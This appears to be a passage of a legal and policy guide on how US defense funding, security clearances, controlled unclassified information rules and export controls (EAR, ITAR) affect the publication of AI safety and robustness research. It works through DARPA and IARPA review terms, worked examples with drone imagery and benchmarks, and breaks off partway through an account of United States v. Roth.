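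Universities mostly try to settle any restrictions when they review the award, before there is a paper. Louisiana Tech's form, for example, had a staff member check each award and consider whether the project needed a technology control plan, which limits who can see controlled information. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *New DOD Guidance on Publication Restrictions* describes DoD-funded research by university researchers as generally free of publication and nationality restrictions, with only "extremely rare and exceptional" exceptions. This slightly overstates the openness of DoD's 2010 memorandum, which does not presume that applied research off campus is open.

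A check at the award stage works only if the award states whether papers must be submitted to DARPA before publication. The simplest solution is a sentence in the award confirming that papers from the fundamental part of the work do not have to be. Without it, a team whose award has no approval clause still has good grounds for publishing, but a cautious university might hold the paper until DARPA replies, which would leave the exemption with little practical effect.

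Authors who don't have to submit a paper can still ask DoD for advice. Under the instruction, DoD may say it has no objection, or it may advise against public presentation and give its reasons. That advice "does not legally bar presentation". A team worried about releasing a new attack could ask and still make its own decision, though it might find a negative answer hard to ignore if it hopes for more defense funding.

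DoD's own employees have less freedom. The Uniformed Services University's *About Publication, Presentation & Poster Clearance* requires students and faculty at that DoD medical school to submit anything intended for public release. To clear a paper, reviewers must find that it discloses nothing classified, does not jeopardise "DoD interests" (which cover much more than classified information) and portrays official policy accurately. The author may still disagree with the policy. If a civilian university team adds a coauthor from a military laboratory, that coauthor will probably need a review, even if the team's own grant has no publication limits.

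### Notice, comment and approval

"Prepublication review" covers arrangements that give a sponsor very different amounts of power. Under a notice term, the authors send the sponsor a copy and may publish without waiting for a reply. Under a comment term, the sponsor has a fixed period, often 30 or 60 days, to suggest changes, and the authors decide whether to make them. Under an approval term, the authors cannot publish until the sponsor agrees. Both the DFARS clause and DARPA's clause are approval terms.

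IARPA says in its standard solicitation language that it does not expect unclassified research to need prepublication review. It asks for a courtesy copy of each paper, typically at least five business days before release, and reserves the right to require approval if it decides that publication might disclose sensitive intelligence information. The wording varies between programmes, and performers may be able to negotiate it in the prototype agreements IARPA now uses.

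For most papers, IARPA's approach is lighter than DARPA's clause for restricted work, since the authors only have to send an email. But it is less predictable, because a DARPA performer learns at the time of award whether papers will need permission, while an IARPA performer may not learn this until a paper is nearly finished. This risk is probably small for a study of public language models. It would be larger for a study of how to detect tampering in a model that an intelligence agency uses, because the choice of test cases could reveal what the agency is worried about.

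Universities can usually accept terms that require notice and comment before publication, because the authors still make the final decision even if they promise to consider the sponsor's comments. For campus research, many universities refuse terms that require the sponsor's approval to publish, and accepting such a term can also change how export controls treat the results. A researcher reading a draft award should check what happens if the sponsor objects or does not answer, because a comment period with no end date can block a paper as effectively as a refusal.

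### Review duties that come with a security clearance

A researcher who accepts a security clearance takes on a personal obligation that no project's award terms can remove. Everyone who gets access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which lasts for life unless the government releases the signer. The signer promises not to disclose classified information and, when unsure whether something is classified, to check with an official first.

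People with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence under extra access restrictions, sign a further agreement. It requires them to submit for review any writing that contains such information, or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before they show it to anyone not authorised to see it. Agencies can add broader duties.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for the agency review he had agreed to. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still held that Snepp had broken his agreement and awarded the government everything he had earned from the book. A person who skips a required review can therefore lose in court even if the review would have found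 nothing to remove.

In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former intelligence and military personnel challenged the review systems of the CIA, DoD, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which includes IARPA. They argued that the rules were vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, finding the systems reasonable under *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. An author can still ask a court to overturn a particular deletion, but a challenge to a whole system is now unlikely to succeed.

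For a safety researcher, the main burden may come years later. Someone who worked on a classified test of a drone's vision system might move to a nonprofit and want to write about how such systems fail. Even if the new employer has no defense funding, the researcher still can't disclose what the test found and may have to submit the article for review. Coauthors who never held a clearance have no such duty, but they would have to wait for the review if they want to publish together.

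There are still good reasons to accept a clearance. It may be the only way to learn how deployed military systems fail, and so which safety problems most need work. Before signing, a researcher should find out which agency's rules will apply and whether they cover all writing on a subject or only writing that might contain classified information. Keeping dated notes of the public sources behind each project also helps show that an idea did not come from classified work.

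### A university team under a company's restricted contract

Suppose a company has a DARPA procurement contract, funded with applied research money (6.2), to build software that warns drone operators when an image classifier is unreliable. The contract contains the DFARS disclosure clause. The company offers a subaward to a university interpretability team, which would look for internal signals that predict a classifier's mistakes. The team plans to work on campus with public models and public images, and it wants to publish a paper, its code and the weights of its sparse autoencoders.

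If nobody raises the question of publication, the restriction passes down to the team. The clause requires the company to put a similar requirement in every subcontract, and subcontractors must send requests for approval through the company to the contracting officer. If the company spends a week checking the paper for its own confidential information and DARPA then asks for three weeks, the team must finish at least four weeks before the conference deadline, with no guarantee of an answer in time.

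The team can do much better by asking, before it signs, for its work to be a separate task in the contract, limited to public models and images. The company and the university agree that the task is fundamental research, and the contracting officer confirms this in writing and records it in the contract. Applied research on campus fits DoD's definition of fundamental research, so the officer has a clear basis for agreeing. The team can then release its results without asking the company or DARPA for approval under the clause, while the rest of the contract stays restricted.

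This is harder if the company's contract uses prototype money (6.3), because the team would then depend on officials choosing to leave the work unrestricted. The company must also be willing to take the request to DARPA. It may see little benefit in that, which is why the university's readiness to turn down the subaward matters.

The company may also want to protect its trade secrets. NSDD-189 does not prevent it from asking for this protection, because the directive binds only federal agencies. The university could offer the company 30 days to identify its own confidential information, but no right to block the rest of the paper.

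Suppose that, eight months into the project, the company offers the team drone footage that DoD has marked as covered defense information. The footage would be a valuable test because a method that works on public photographs may fail on aerial images. But if the team uses it in its open task, the project no longer meets the conditions of the exception, and unreleased results could become subject to approval. It is safer for the company to run the team's published code on the footage in its own part of the contract. The team can then publish the method and its results on public images, but readers will not learn how well the method works on the drone footage.

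The company might also invite one of the team's postdocs to get a Secret clearance and attend a briefing on the drone's known failures. The postdoc would then know better which experiments to run, but could not tell the others why. If the postdoc proposed an experiment that exposed one of those failures in a public model, the team might need an official to confirm that the paper disclosed nothing classified. To avoid that, the team could send someone to the briefing who isn't working on the open task.

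## Controlled unclassified information and distribution statements

Drone footage marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) can change the terms of a whole project because CUI is subject to its own body of law, even though reading it doesn't require a security clearance.

### Where the CUI system comes from

Before 2010, federal agencies used more than 100 markings for unclassified information they wanted to protect, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. "For official use only" was a common one. Agencies had made up many of these markings themselves and handled the information inconsistently. President Obama's Executive Order 13556 set up a single system in November 2010 and put the National Archives in charge of it. The detailed regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, followed in September 2016. DoD issued Instruction 5200.48, which applies the system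 inside the department, in March 2020, according to a chronology in *The Government Contractor* (2024).

The regulation restrains officials as well as researchers. The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) allows an agency to control unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits it. The agency must also use a category from the National Archives' public registry. An agency head's general authority to make decisions or assess risks is not enough. A programme manager therefore needs a category that fits the paper, and cannot mark it CUI simply because they think it would help an adversary.

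CUI must also be information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for or on behalf of the government. Results under a procurement contract are easier to describe as made for the government than results under a grant. But the regulation lists grants among the agreements that can carry CUI terms, so a grantee should check the award for those terms rather than rely on its type.

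### Who may designate information, and how to object

Many more people can designate CUI than can classify information, because the regulation lets any "authorized holder" with an agency's permission make the designation. The holder determines that a specific item belongs in a CUI category and tells recipients its status. In a research contract, the agency usually identifies the controlled information in advance, and the performer marks the documents it produces.

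A team that holds CUI must protect it even if it isn't marked. This rule is hard to follow when the team can't tell whether the information qualifies as CUI.

Officials are not allowed to use a marking to hide negligence or avoid embarrassment. If a test shows that a military vehicle's vision system fails in light rain, they can't mark the result to protect the programme's reputation, but they may be able to mark it because it describes how a military system performs. An outsider would struggle to tell which was the real reason.

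A researcher who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give an expected timetable, let the challenger explain their reasons, and provide contact details for the official who will decide. Authorized holders can challenge anonymously, and the agency must protect them from retribution. If they disagree with the decision, they can take the dispute to the National Archives and then, through the White House budget office, to the president. But the information stays controlled throughout, and the regulation gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. It also sets no deadline for a decision, so a team could win its challenge a year after the conference where it planned to present.

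### Categories an AI project could meet

The most important category for AI research is controlled technical information (CTI), which the Department of Defense (DoD) defines as "technical information with military or space application" that is subject to controls on its use or release. DoD's *Clarifying Guidance for Marking and Handling Controlled Technical Information* (2021) gives examples including software, datasets, studies and analyses that someone could use or adapt to design, produce or operate military equipment, and technical information from the development, purchase or maintenance of DoD systems.

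The definition of CTI is narrower than these examples suggest. The information must already be subject to controls, so military usefulness alone does not make it CTI. Otherwise, the category might include almost any useful result in adversarial robustness, because a method that makes a commercial image classifier more reliable could probably be adapted for a drone. The definition also excludes anything lawfully available to the public without restrictions. This exclusion covers public datasets, public models and published papers, but not results the team has yet to release.

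An AI project could also meet several other categories in the registry:

- Export-controlled information, such as technical data about a defense article.
- Information about vulnerabilities in government computer systems, which might include a working attack on an agency's chatbot.
- Operations security information, such as footage that reveals where a unit flies its drones.
- Proprietary business information, such as model weights that a company gave an agency in confidence.
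- Privacy information, if people in a dataset are identifiable.

None of these fits most interpretability work on public language models. The risk rises when a project takes in government data or studies a system the government uses.

### Distribution statements A to F

DoD requires controlled technical information (CTI) to carry a distribution statement. Information counts as CTI only if it would meet the criteria for one of statements B to F.

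| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone; DoD has approved public release |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | DoD and US DoD contractors |
| E | DoD components only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling DoD office, or a higher DoD authority, approves |

Statements B to E also give a reason, such as critical technology, export control or vulnerability information, and name the DoD office that controls the document. Requests to change the statement should go to that office.

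Only statement A allows a document to be released publicly. The differences among the other statements matter more for collaboration, because they determine who can receive a document. A university team with a DoD contract might lawfully receive a report under statement D and discuss it with another DoD contractor that needs it for its work, but neither could put the report on a public website. Under statement E, the university team could not normally get the report, even if it worked on the same programme.

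### The power to withhold technical data

Behind some of these restrictions is a statute, 10 U.S.C. 130. Congress passed it in 1983, when officials worried that foreign buyers could use freedom-of-information requests to get military data they could not lawfully export. It lets the secretary of defense withhold technical data from the public if all of these conditions hold:

- The data have a military or space application.
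- DoD possesses or controls them.
- Exporting them lawfully would require government approval or a licence.

The secretary may not use this power if the export regulations already authorise export under a general, unrestricted licence or an exemption.

Section 130 is an act of Congress, so it fits the exception in NSDD-189 even on a strict reading. But it does not let the secretary withhold findings that fall outside export controls, as the published results of fundamental research generally do. The statute also concerns what DoD itself discloses. DoD could refuse to give a journalist its copy of a university's report, but the university would not violate section 130 by publishing data it holds independently. A ban on publishing that data would have to come from the award, export controls or classification.

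### How a marking blocks a paper

If a paper draws on a DoD test report marked as CUI, paraphrasing the material doesn't remove the controls, because the regulation counts paraphrasing as re-use of the information. The team also can't rely on submitting the draft to a conference in confidence, because each recipient must have a lawful government purpose for receiving CUI, and an anonymous reviewer abroad is unlikely to have one.

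The team would first ask the agency that designated the information as CUI to lift the controls, a step called decontrol. Decontrol alone does not authorise publication, so the team would still need any public-release approval that its agreement or DoD policy requires. CUI that appears online without permission is still CUI for those who must protect it.

Researchers can reduce the damage by asking for more precise markings. The regulation encourages agencies to mark individual paragraphs, tables and images, so a team may learn that only two pages of a 40-page report are controlled. Where feasible, agencies must also give a date or event after which the control ends. A team that needs a dataset for a benchmark could ask for a date before the planned release.

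A university's duties to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) come mainly from its agreements. If an agency shares CUI without a formal agreement, the regulation requires the agency only to "strongly encourage" the recipient to protect it. A researcher would still be unwise to treat this as permission to publish, because export controls might apply to the same data.

### Whether fundamental research can involve CUI

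Under DoD's 2021 guidance, fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information", which is roughly the controlled unclassified information (CUI) involved in a contract. If officials have determined that a project is fundamental research and its scope has not changed, a reviewer should not be able to mark the finished paper as CUI.

The same definition lets officials restrict a project from the start by refusing to treat it as fundamental research if they expect it to use or produce CUI. The word "cannot" therefore protects only projects that already have fundamental status. Researchers have some protection because senior officials must make this decision before the programme begins and may not delegate it further.

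The guidance leaves it to the people who oversee the programme to decide whether research that is not fundamental is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and recognises that it does not always qualify. A team could therefore need permission to publish under the contract's disclosure clause and still be free to keep its data on ordinary university computers. If an official treats all non-fundamental research as CUI, the team can cite this guidance.

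Before modifying an awarded contract, DoD should determine whether the changed work still counts as fundamental research. The guidance does not explain what happens to results produced before the change. Papers, code and datasets that the team has already lawfully released are outside the definition of controlled technical information (CTI), but unreleased results could lose the disclosure clause's exception for fundamental research. A team that expects to receive controlled data should therefore release its finished work first.

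Informal changes are harder to handle. For example, an officer might email a graduate student a folder of test images with no marking and no contract modification. If the student suspects that the images are CUI, the regulation advises notifying the agency that sent them. The laboratory should also keep the folder off its shared storage until the agency answers, because the images are much harder to separate from other results once someone has trained a model on them.

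### Security requirements and their cost

Contractors that hold CUI also have to meet a security standard. They have to distinguish CUI from federal contract information, a broader class of non-public information that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract.

| | Federal contract information | CUI |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An unpublished progress report | Marked sensor data from a weapon |
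| Security standard | Basic safeguards in a FAR clause, since June 2016 | NIST SP 800-171, which DoD contractors had to implement by the end of 2017 |
| CMMC level | Level 1 | Usually Level 2 |
| Usual check in late 2026 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every three years, with a yearly affirmation |

DoD enforces Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2 has 110 requirements, including limits on who can use a system, activity logs and encryption. These are hard to apply to the large shared clusters on which university AI groups train their models, where hundreds of people from different departments may have accounts. Universities often build a small separate system for CUI, which may have far fewer of the specialised chips the work needs. Any commercial cloud service used for CUI must also meet a federal security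 baseline.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is DoD's programme for checking that contractors meet these standards. It applies to procurement contracts, not grants. The programme rule took effect in December 2024. DoD began putting CMMC requirements in contracts on 10 November 2025, the start of the first of four phases described in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. A contract for fundamental research should not need Level 2, because it involves no CUI. It might still need Level 1 if the university holds federal contract information, which is non-public and does not include results intended for publication.

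Phase 2 would have required many Level 2 contractors to pass an assessment by an outside company from 10 November 2026. DoD suspended it on 13 July in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) but kept the self-assessments. According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), officials also told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations, but the DFARS clause on protecting CUI was still fully in force. The suspension therefore saves a university the price of an assessment, which DoD had estimated at about $105,000 over three years for a small organisation, but not the cost of building and running a compliant system. DoD left that cost out of its estimate because contractors already had to meet the standard.

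Universities have asked for more than a pause. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education, told DoD that more flexible requirements would make compliance easier and asked for better access to its compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Mistakes can also be expensive, because the False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors that misrepresent their compliance. In 2024 the Justice Department sued Georgia Tech over cybersecurity on Air Force and DARPA contracts. The university responded that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that the government had itself publicised the findings. Georgia Tech settled in 2025 for $875,000, with no finding of liability. The case is a good reason to get DoD's view of a project's status in writing.

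### Complaints about marking, and the unfinished government-wide rule

Contractors have long complained that officials mark information inconsistently. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) cites an industry source who said that many contractors do not know exactly what CUI is, "despite their best efforts", and that agencies do not always mark it clearly. A cautious university may therefore treat too much information as controlled, delaying papers that nobody had a legal reason to restrict.

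DoD has accepted part of this criticism. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said in September 2026 that DoD had received more than 1,100 responses to its review of CMMC and that over half supported the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that DoD was also considering the complaints about inconsistent marking. But Davies said cybersecurity remained critical, especially against threats from advanced AI. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that DoD's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October. The complaints show that contractors find the markings confusing, but not how often officials wrongly mark university research.

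Most agencies outside DoD still lack a common procurement rule for CUI. The Federal Register (2025) published a first proposal in January 2025, and the government issued a revised one in June 2026. Comments closed on 23 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in October, and procurement lawyers told Starks that it could become final by the end of the year, though the end of President Trump's term was a safer estimate. The revised proposal would require contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171 and report incidents involving CUI within 72 hours, up from eight hours in the earlier draft.

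The most useful part of the proposal for researchers may be a form that the agency would have to complete to identify the CUI in each contract (Mayer Brown, 2026). A university team could then learn before signing whether the agency expected any CUI, and could question a marking that did not match the form. The proposal still leaves some uncertainty. EDUCAUSE asked for objective indicators of what counts as "clear evidence" that information is probably CUI with a missing or incorrect marking.

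### A robustness benchmark, before and after sensor data

Suppose a university team builds a benchmark to measure how well object detectors work in bad conditions. The team adds fog, blur and printed adversarial patterns to 20,000 public street photographs and records how often ten public detectors miss a vehicle. DoD pays for the work through a contract, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research. The team can publish everything, provided the photographs' licences allow it.

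DoD then offers the team 5,000 infrared images from the camera of a drone in service and access to the drone's detector. The images are CTI under statement D. The team wants to know whether its results on photographs predict failures on the real system, which is a better scientific question than its original one. The new data would affect each output differently.

| Output | Can the team publish it? |
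|---|---|
| Original images, code and scores | Yes, and preferably before the new data arrive |
| General method for adding fog, blur and patterns | Yes, if the team developed it without the drone data |
| Infrared images, including altered copies | No, unless DoD decontrols and releases them |
| Code settings tuned to the infrared camera | Only after DoD review, because they may reveal how the camera works |
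| Public detectors' scores on the infrared images | Only after DoD review |
| The drone detector's error rates | Probably not, because they describe how a military system performs |
| Adversarial patterns that defeat the drone's detector | Probably not, and DoD might classify them |
| Weights of a model trained on the infrared images | Uncertain; the team should treat them as controlled until DoD decides |

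The weights are the least settled case. Under the regulation, re-use involves incorporating, restating or paraphrasing information in a new document, and a trained model does not obviously do any of these. But models can memorise some of their training images, and someone with the weights might recover them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the detector's internal activity raises a similar problem, since it may reveal which features of a vehicle the detector relies on.

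The safest arrangement is to keep the public benchmark as a separate portion of the contract, with its own storage, and to run the drone experiments on a system that meets NIST SP 800-171. The team could also ask DoD to release a single summary figure, such as the correlation between the detectors' rankings on the two sets of images. Other researchers would then know, without seeing any images or error rates, whether the public benchmark predicts performance in the field well. DoD might refuse, and if it agreed, outsiders could not check the figure.

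## When research results fall outside export controls

A result that carries no marking and needs no sponsor's approval may still be subject to export controls. Most open research falls outside them under provisions known as the fundamental-research exclusion. A team checks its own project against the text of the rule, without applying to any office, and needs no licence if the project meets the conditions.

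The fundamental-research exemption has two versions. One is in the EAR, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, and the other is in the ITAR, the State Department's rules for defense articles. Research on public AI models will usually involve only the EAR version, which is more generous.

A team whose research fails the EAR test may not need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that this depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the planned use. Technology that falls under the EAR but is not on the Commerce Department's control list is classified as EAR99, and a team can send it to most countries without a licence.

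### The conditions in 15 CFR 734.8

The BIS provision *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes technology and software from the EAR if they come out of fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them.

The terms "technology" and "software" together cover a paper's methods and code. BIS's 2015 draft mentioned only technology. Thirty-two commenters objected, many arguing that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as in English, and BIS added software to the final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Physical objects remain outside the exclusion. BIS's question-and-answer document of the same title, also from 2016, includes the example of a British and American university project on the Marburg virus. The universities can exchange methods and results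 freely, but they need a licence to ship virus samples to Britain. A robustness team could likewise email its attack images to a coauthor in London, but it would have to check the rules before shipping a drone.

The exclusion covers what "arises during" the research as well as the final results, so unfinished code and interim scores can qualify. It does not cover controlled technology or software given to the team for the work, which matters when the model under study is controlled.

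BIS's definition of fundamental research follows NSDD-189 in covering research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It adds the requirement that the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". In 2016 BIS dropped the words "basic and applied" because it considered openness the core of the idea. A team with prototype funding would still have to show that it was doing research, even if its results were open, because BIS regards its definition as having the same scope as NSDD-189's, which excludes industrial development.

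Finally, the researchers must intend to publish and be free to do so. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it, so a team whose paper NeurIPS rejects can keep discussing it with colleagues abroad. Results that nobody plans to write up are a harder case. A proposal or project page that promises to release all results would help show that the team intended to publish.

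One commenter on the 2016 rule argued that the government may restrict research it funds only by classifying it, which is close to the policy in NSDD-189. BIS replied that this was incorrect and that it has authority to control unclassified technology. BIS's position is compatible with the directive, which makes an exception for statutes.

### Reviews that leave the exclusion intact

A sponsor can look at a paper before publication without ending the exclusion if the review is one of these:

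- A check that publication would not damage patent rights, if it delays the paper only temporarily.
- A sponsor's check that the paper does not accidentally disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied.
- An internal review of papers by scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, under a system their institution has set up.

A company that funds a university interpretability project can take 30 days to review the work for its own trade secrets. If the terms also let it use the review to decide whether the team's new results should become trade secrets, BIS says the research is no longer fundamental, even if the company would need the team's cooperation to keep the results secret.

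Under the EAR, results from a project with a government approval term, such as DARPA's clause for restricted work, can still qualify for the exclusion, although the definition seems to disqualify any project that accepts such a term. A note to the rule says that government-funded results can qualify once the team has satisfied all the government's national security controls and is free to publish. The exclusion is suspended until then. The note gives limits on foreign participants as another example of such a control. A general reminder to obey export laws is not one, so a university need not contest that sentence in a draft award.

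The rules are less clear while the team waits for clearance. BIS considers a DoD contract that gives the department 90 days to review papers and requires its approval of foreign staff. The bureau says the EAR do not restrict exports consistent with those terms, but a researcher who breaks them risks criminal penalties under the EAR as well as a claim for breach of contract. This closely follows an older provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 734.11 Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls*, which BIS removed in 2016. The note that replaced it requires the team to be free to publish. If DoD has approved a postdoc from China but has not yet cleared the paper, BIS's answer suggests that the postdoc can see the results, but the text of the rule leaves some doubt. A careful university would ask BIS before sharing them.

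Some institutions apply a stricter test. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted neither a requirement for sponsor approval to publish nor citizenship limits on the team.

### What happens when researchers hold something back

Safety researchers sometimes withhold part of a result because they think it is dangerous. For example, a team might describe a new way to bypass language models' safeguards but keep the working prompts private. BIS addresses a nearly identical case, in which an investigator removes methods or outcomes from a paper because of security concerns. The removed material becomes subject to the EAR, but the rest of the research does not.

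The team would then have to treat the private prompts as a possible export, and check whether it needed a licence, whenever it shared them with someone abroad. It might well not need one, since prompts of this kind would often be EAR99. A team that posted every prompt online would not have to check, so the rule creates extra work for the more cautious team.

The change is not retroactive. If the team sends the prompts to a coauthor in Toronto in March and decides in June to withhold them, the March transfer does not become a violation, but sending them again in July might need a licence. If the team later publishes everything, the prompts are no longer subject to the EAR.

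Many teams delay releasing an attack for a few months so that a developer can fix the flaw, which is different from withholding it. BIS's 2015 draft would have required researchers to be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS removed those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity. A team that has set a release date still intends to publish, and nobody else can stop it. That is a good argument that the exclusion applies, although the commenter's reasoning doesn't quite cover delays for security reasons. The team should put the release date in writing.

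### Published papers, posted code and open weights

Once material is public, the team no longer needs to show that it came from fundamental research. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. One commenter on the 2015 draft called this a loophole because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for keeping the material up, but BIS kept the provision.

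The rule also allows authors to send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to coauthors, journal reviewers and organisers of open conferences in any country before publication, if they intend it to become public once accepted. A conference is open if any technically qualified person may attend and take notes. An invitation-only workshop can qualify if the organisers choose attendees for their scientific competence and let them take notes.

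Researchers must still follow the terms of their award when export controls don't apply to their results. BIS says that a researcher can export a paper under the EAR even if its release breaks an agreement with a government sponsor, but that the sponsor can still enforce the agreement.

Section 734.7 does not mention model weights, but a file that anyone may download and share fits its general wording. BIS took that view when it first tried to control weights, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and expressly excluded any model "published" under section 734.7(a), and argues that exemptions like this one made the rule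 largely symbolic. For a safety team that releases an autoencoder's weights, the exemption is useful evidence of how BIS reads its own regulation.

The Commerce Department never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule amends several parts of the EAR, including Part 734, but its summary covers chips and data centres and lists no change to how published material is treated. The administration has also shown little interest in controlling open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed such controls.

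Encryption is the main exception. Published encryption software in control-list category 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code (the compiled form a computer runs) and the matching source code meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). Code for finding features in a neural network would not normally fall into that category. A team that writes its own encryption, perhaps to let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights, should check whether these rules apply before posting the code.

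Under another exception, files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm stay subject to export controls even after someone has posted them online. BIS could presumably write a similar exception for attack files, though that exception might face a First Amendment challenge.

### Where the ITAR version is narrower

The State Department's provision, 22 CFR 120.34, includes fundamental research in its definition of "public domain". CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34* reproduces the text as of February 2026.

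| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do fundamental research | Any institution | Accredited universities and colleges in the United States |
| Sponsor's check for patents or its own secrets | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Government approval term | Exclusion returns once the team has clearance | Research is not fundamental |
| Posting online | Enough by itself, apart from the exceptions | Not listed; general public release requires agency approval |
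| Presenting at an open conference | Any country | United States only |

Accepting a restriction has a more lasting effect under the ITAR. University research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept "other restrictions on publication", or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The provision does not restore fundamental status when the restrictions end. A team can still put a particular paper in the public domain if the responsible agency approves its release, but that approval would not release the team's unpublished data and code.

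Even unrestricted university work may have less protection before publication. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not count as public domain without an agency's approval. That reading is cautious, because the provision's test is whether researchers ordinarily publish the resulting information. Still, a university that follows the warning would keep drafts away from foreign colleagues.

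In 2015, the State Department proposed new definitions that would have moved its rules closer to the EAR. BIS copied two of the draft's notes on government review into its own rule. Eleven commenters warned BIS that different standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult. The State Department put off its revision, and the February 2026 text of its rules still contains neither note.

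### A university, a nonprofit and a company doing the same work

If a university group, a nonprofit safety institute and an AI company all train sparse autoencoders on the same public language model and plan to publish everything, all three can claim the fundamental-research exclusion under the EAR. BIS identifies fundamental research by the intention and freedom to publish it, wherever it takes place. The university group's research is also presumed to be fundamental, but the presumption fails if the project does not meet the conditions.

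Company researchers probably have the most questions to resolve. Many companies make researchers clear papers internally, and if the company can withhold results, those results are subject to the EAR until it clears them. BIS gives the example of a corporate laser researcher who wants to discuss unpublished results with a visitor from Vietnam. The researcher may need a licence before the company's review, but not afterwards if the company allows everything to be published and the researcher intends to publish it.

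A nonprofit can have the same problem without noticing it. Some safety organisations might reasonably want a committee to decide whether a finding is too dangerous to release. If that committee can block a paper, the authors are not yet free to publish, and the organisation should settle whether they can before it sends the results abroad. A committee that only gives advice would not cause this problem.

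The ITAR treat the university, the company and the nonprofit differently only if their work produces technical data about a defense article. Training autoencoders on a public language model would not ordinarily produce such data. If the groups studied a military system instead, only the university could claim fundamental research. The company and the nonprofit would need another route, such as approval for public release. Adding a university partner would not obviously solve the problem for the nonprofit's own staff, because the provision covers research at the university.

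### Deemed exports

Export controls also apply inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there is a "deemed export" to that person's country. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. The EAR rule does not apply to object code, so a student might be allowed to run a program but not to read its source code.

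The EAR determine a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR.

A release under the EAR requires someone to learn something. BIS says theoretical access is not enough, and neither is a brief look at equipment that reveals nothing about how to make it. A student whose account can open a folder of controlled code has not received the code until they see it. But a laboratory that relied on this would have to know who had opened which files.

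The fundamental-research exclusion removes most of these problems. A foreign student can work on an open project without a licence if the team also intends to publish any information it receives for the work. According to BIS, a professor probably needs no licence to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished research if that research is fundamental. The bureau adds that the professor should assume someone will later question the visitor about anything of military value. A professor can also discuss unpublished results in a catalogue course with students of any nationality, although any promises in the grant still apply.

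### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing defense research with foreign students and taking some of it to China. He was a minority owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma actuators, devices to help control the flight of small military drones. The company subcontracted part of the work to Roth and his university laboratory, according to Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

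As Judge Boyce Martin (2011) recounts in *USA v. John Roth, et al*, Roth signed a subcontract for the project's second phase that acknowledged export controls and barred foreign nationals from the work. He nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. After Sherman objected, they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation failed, and Dai began to receive the weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device for testing the actuators. Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student whom Roth wanted to replace Dai, had access to it several times.

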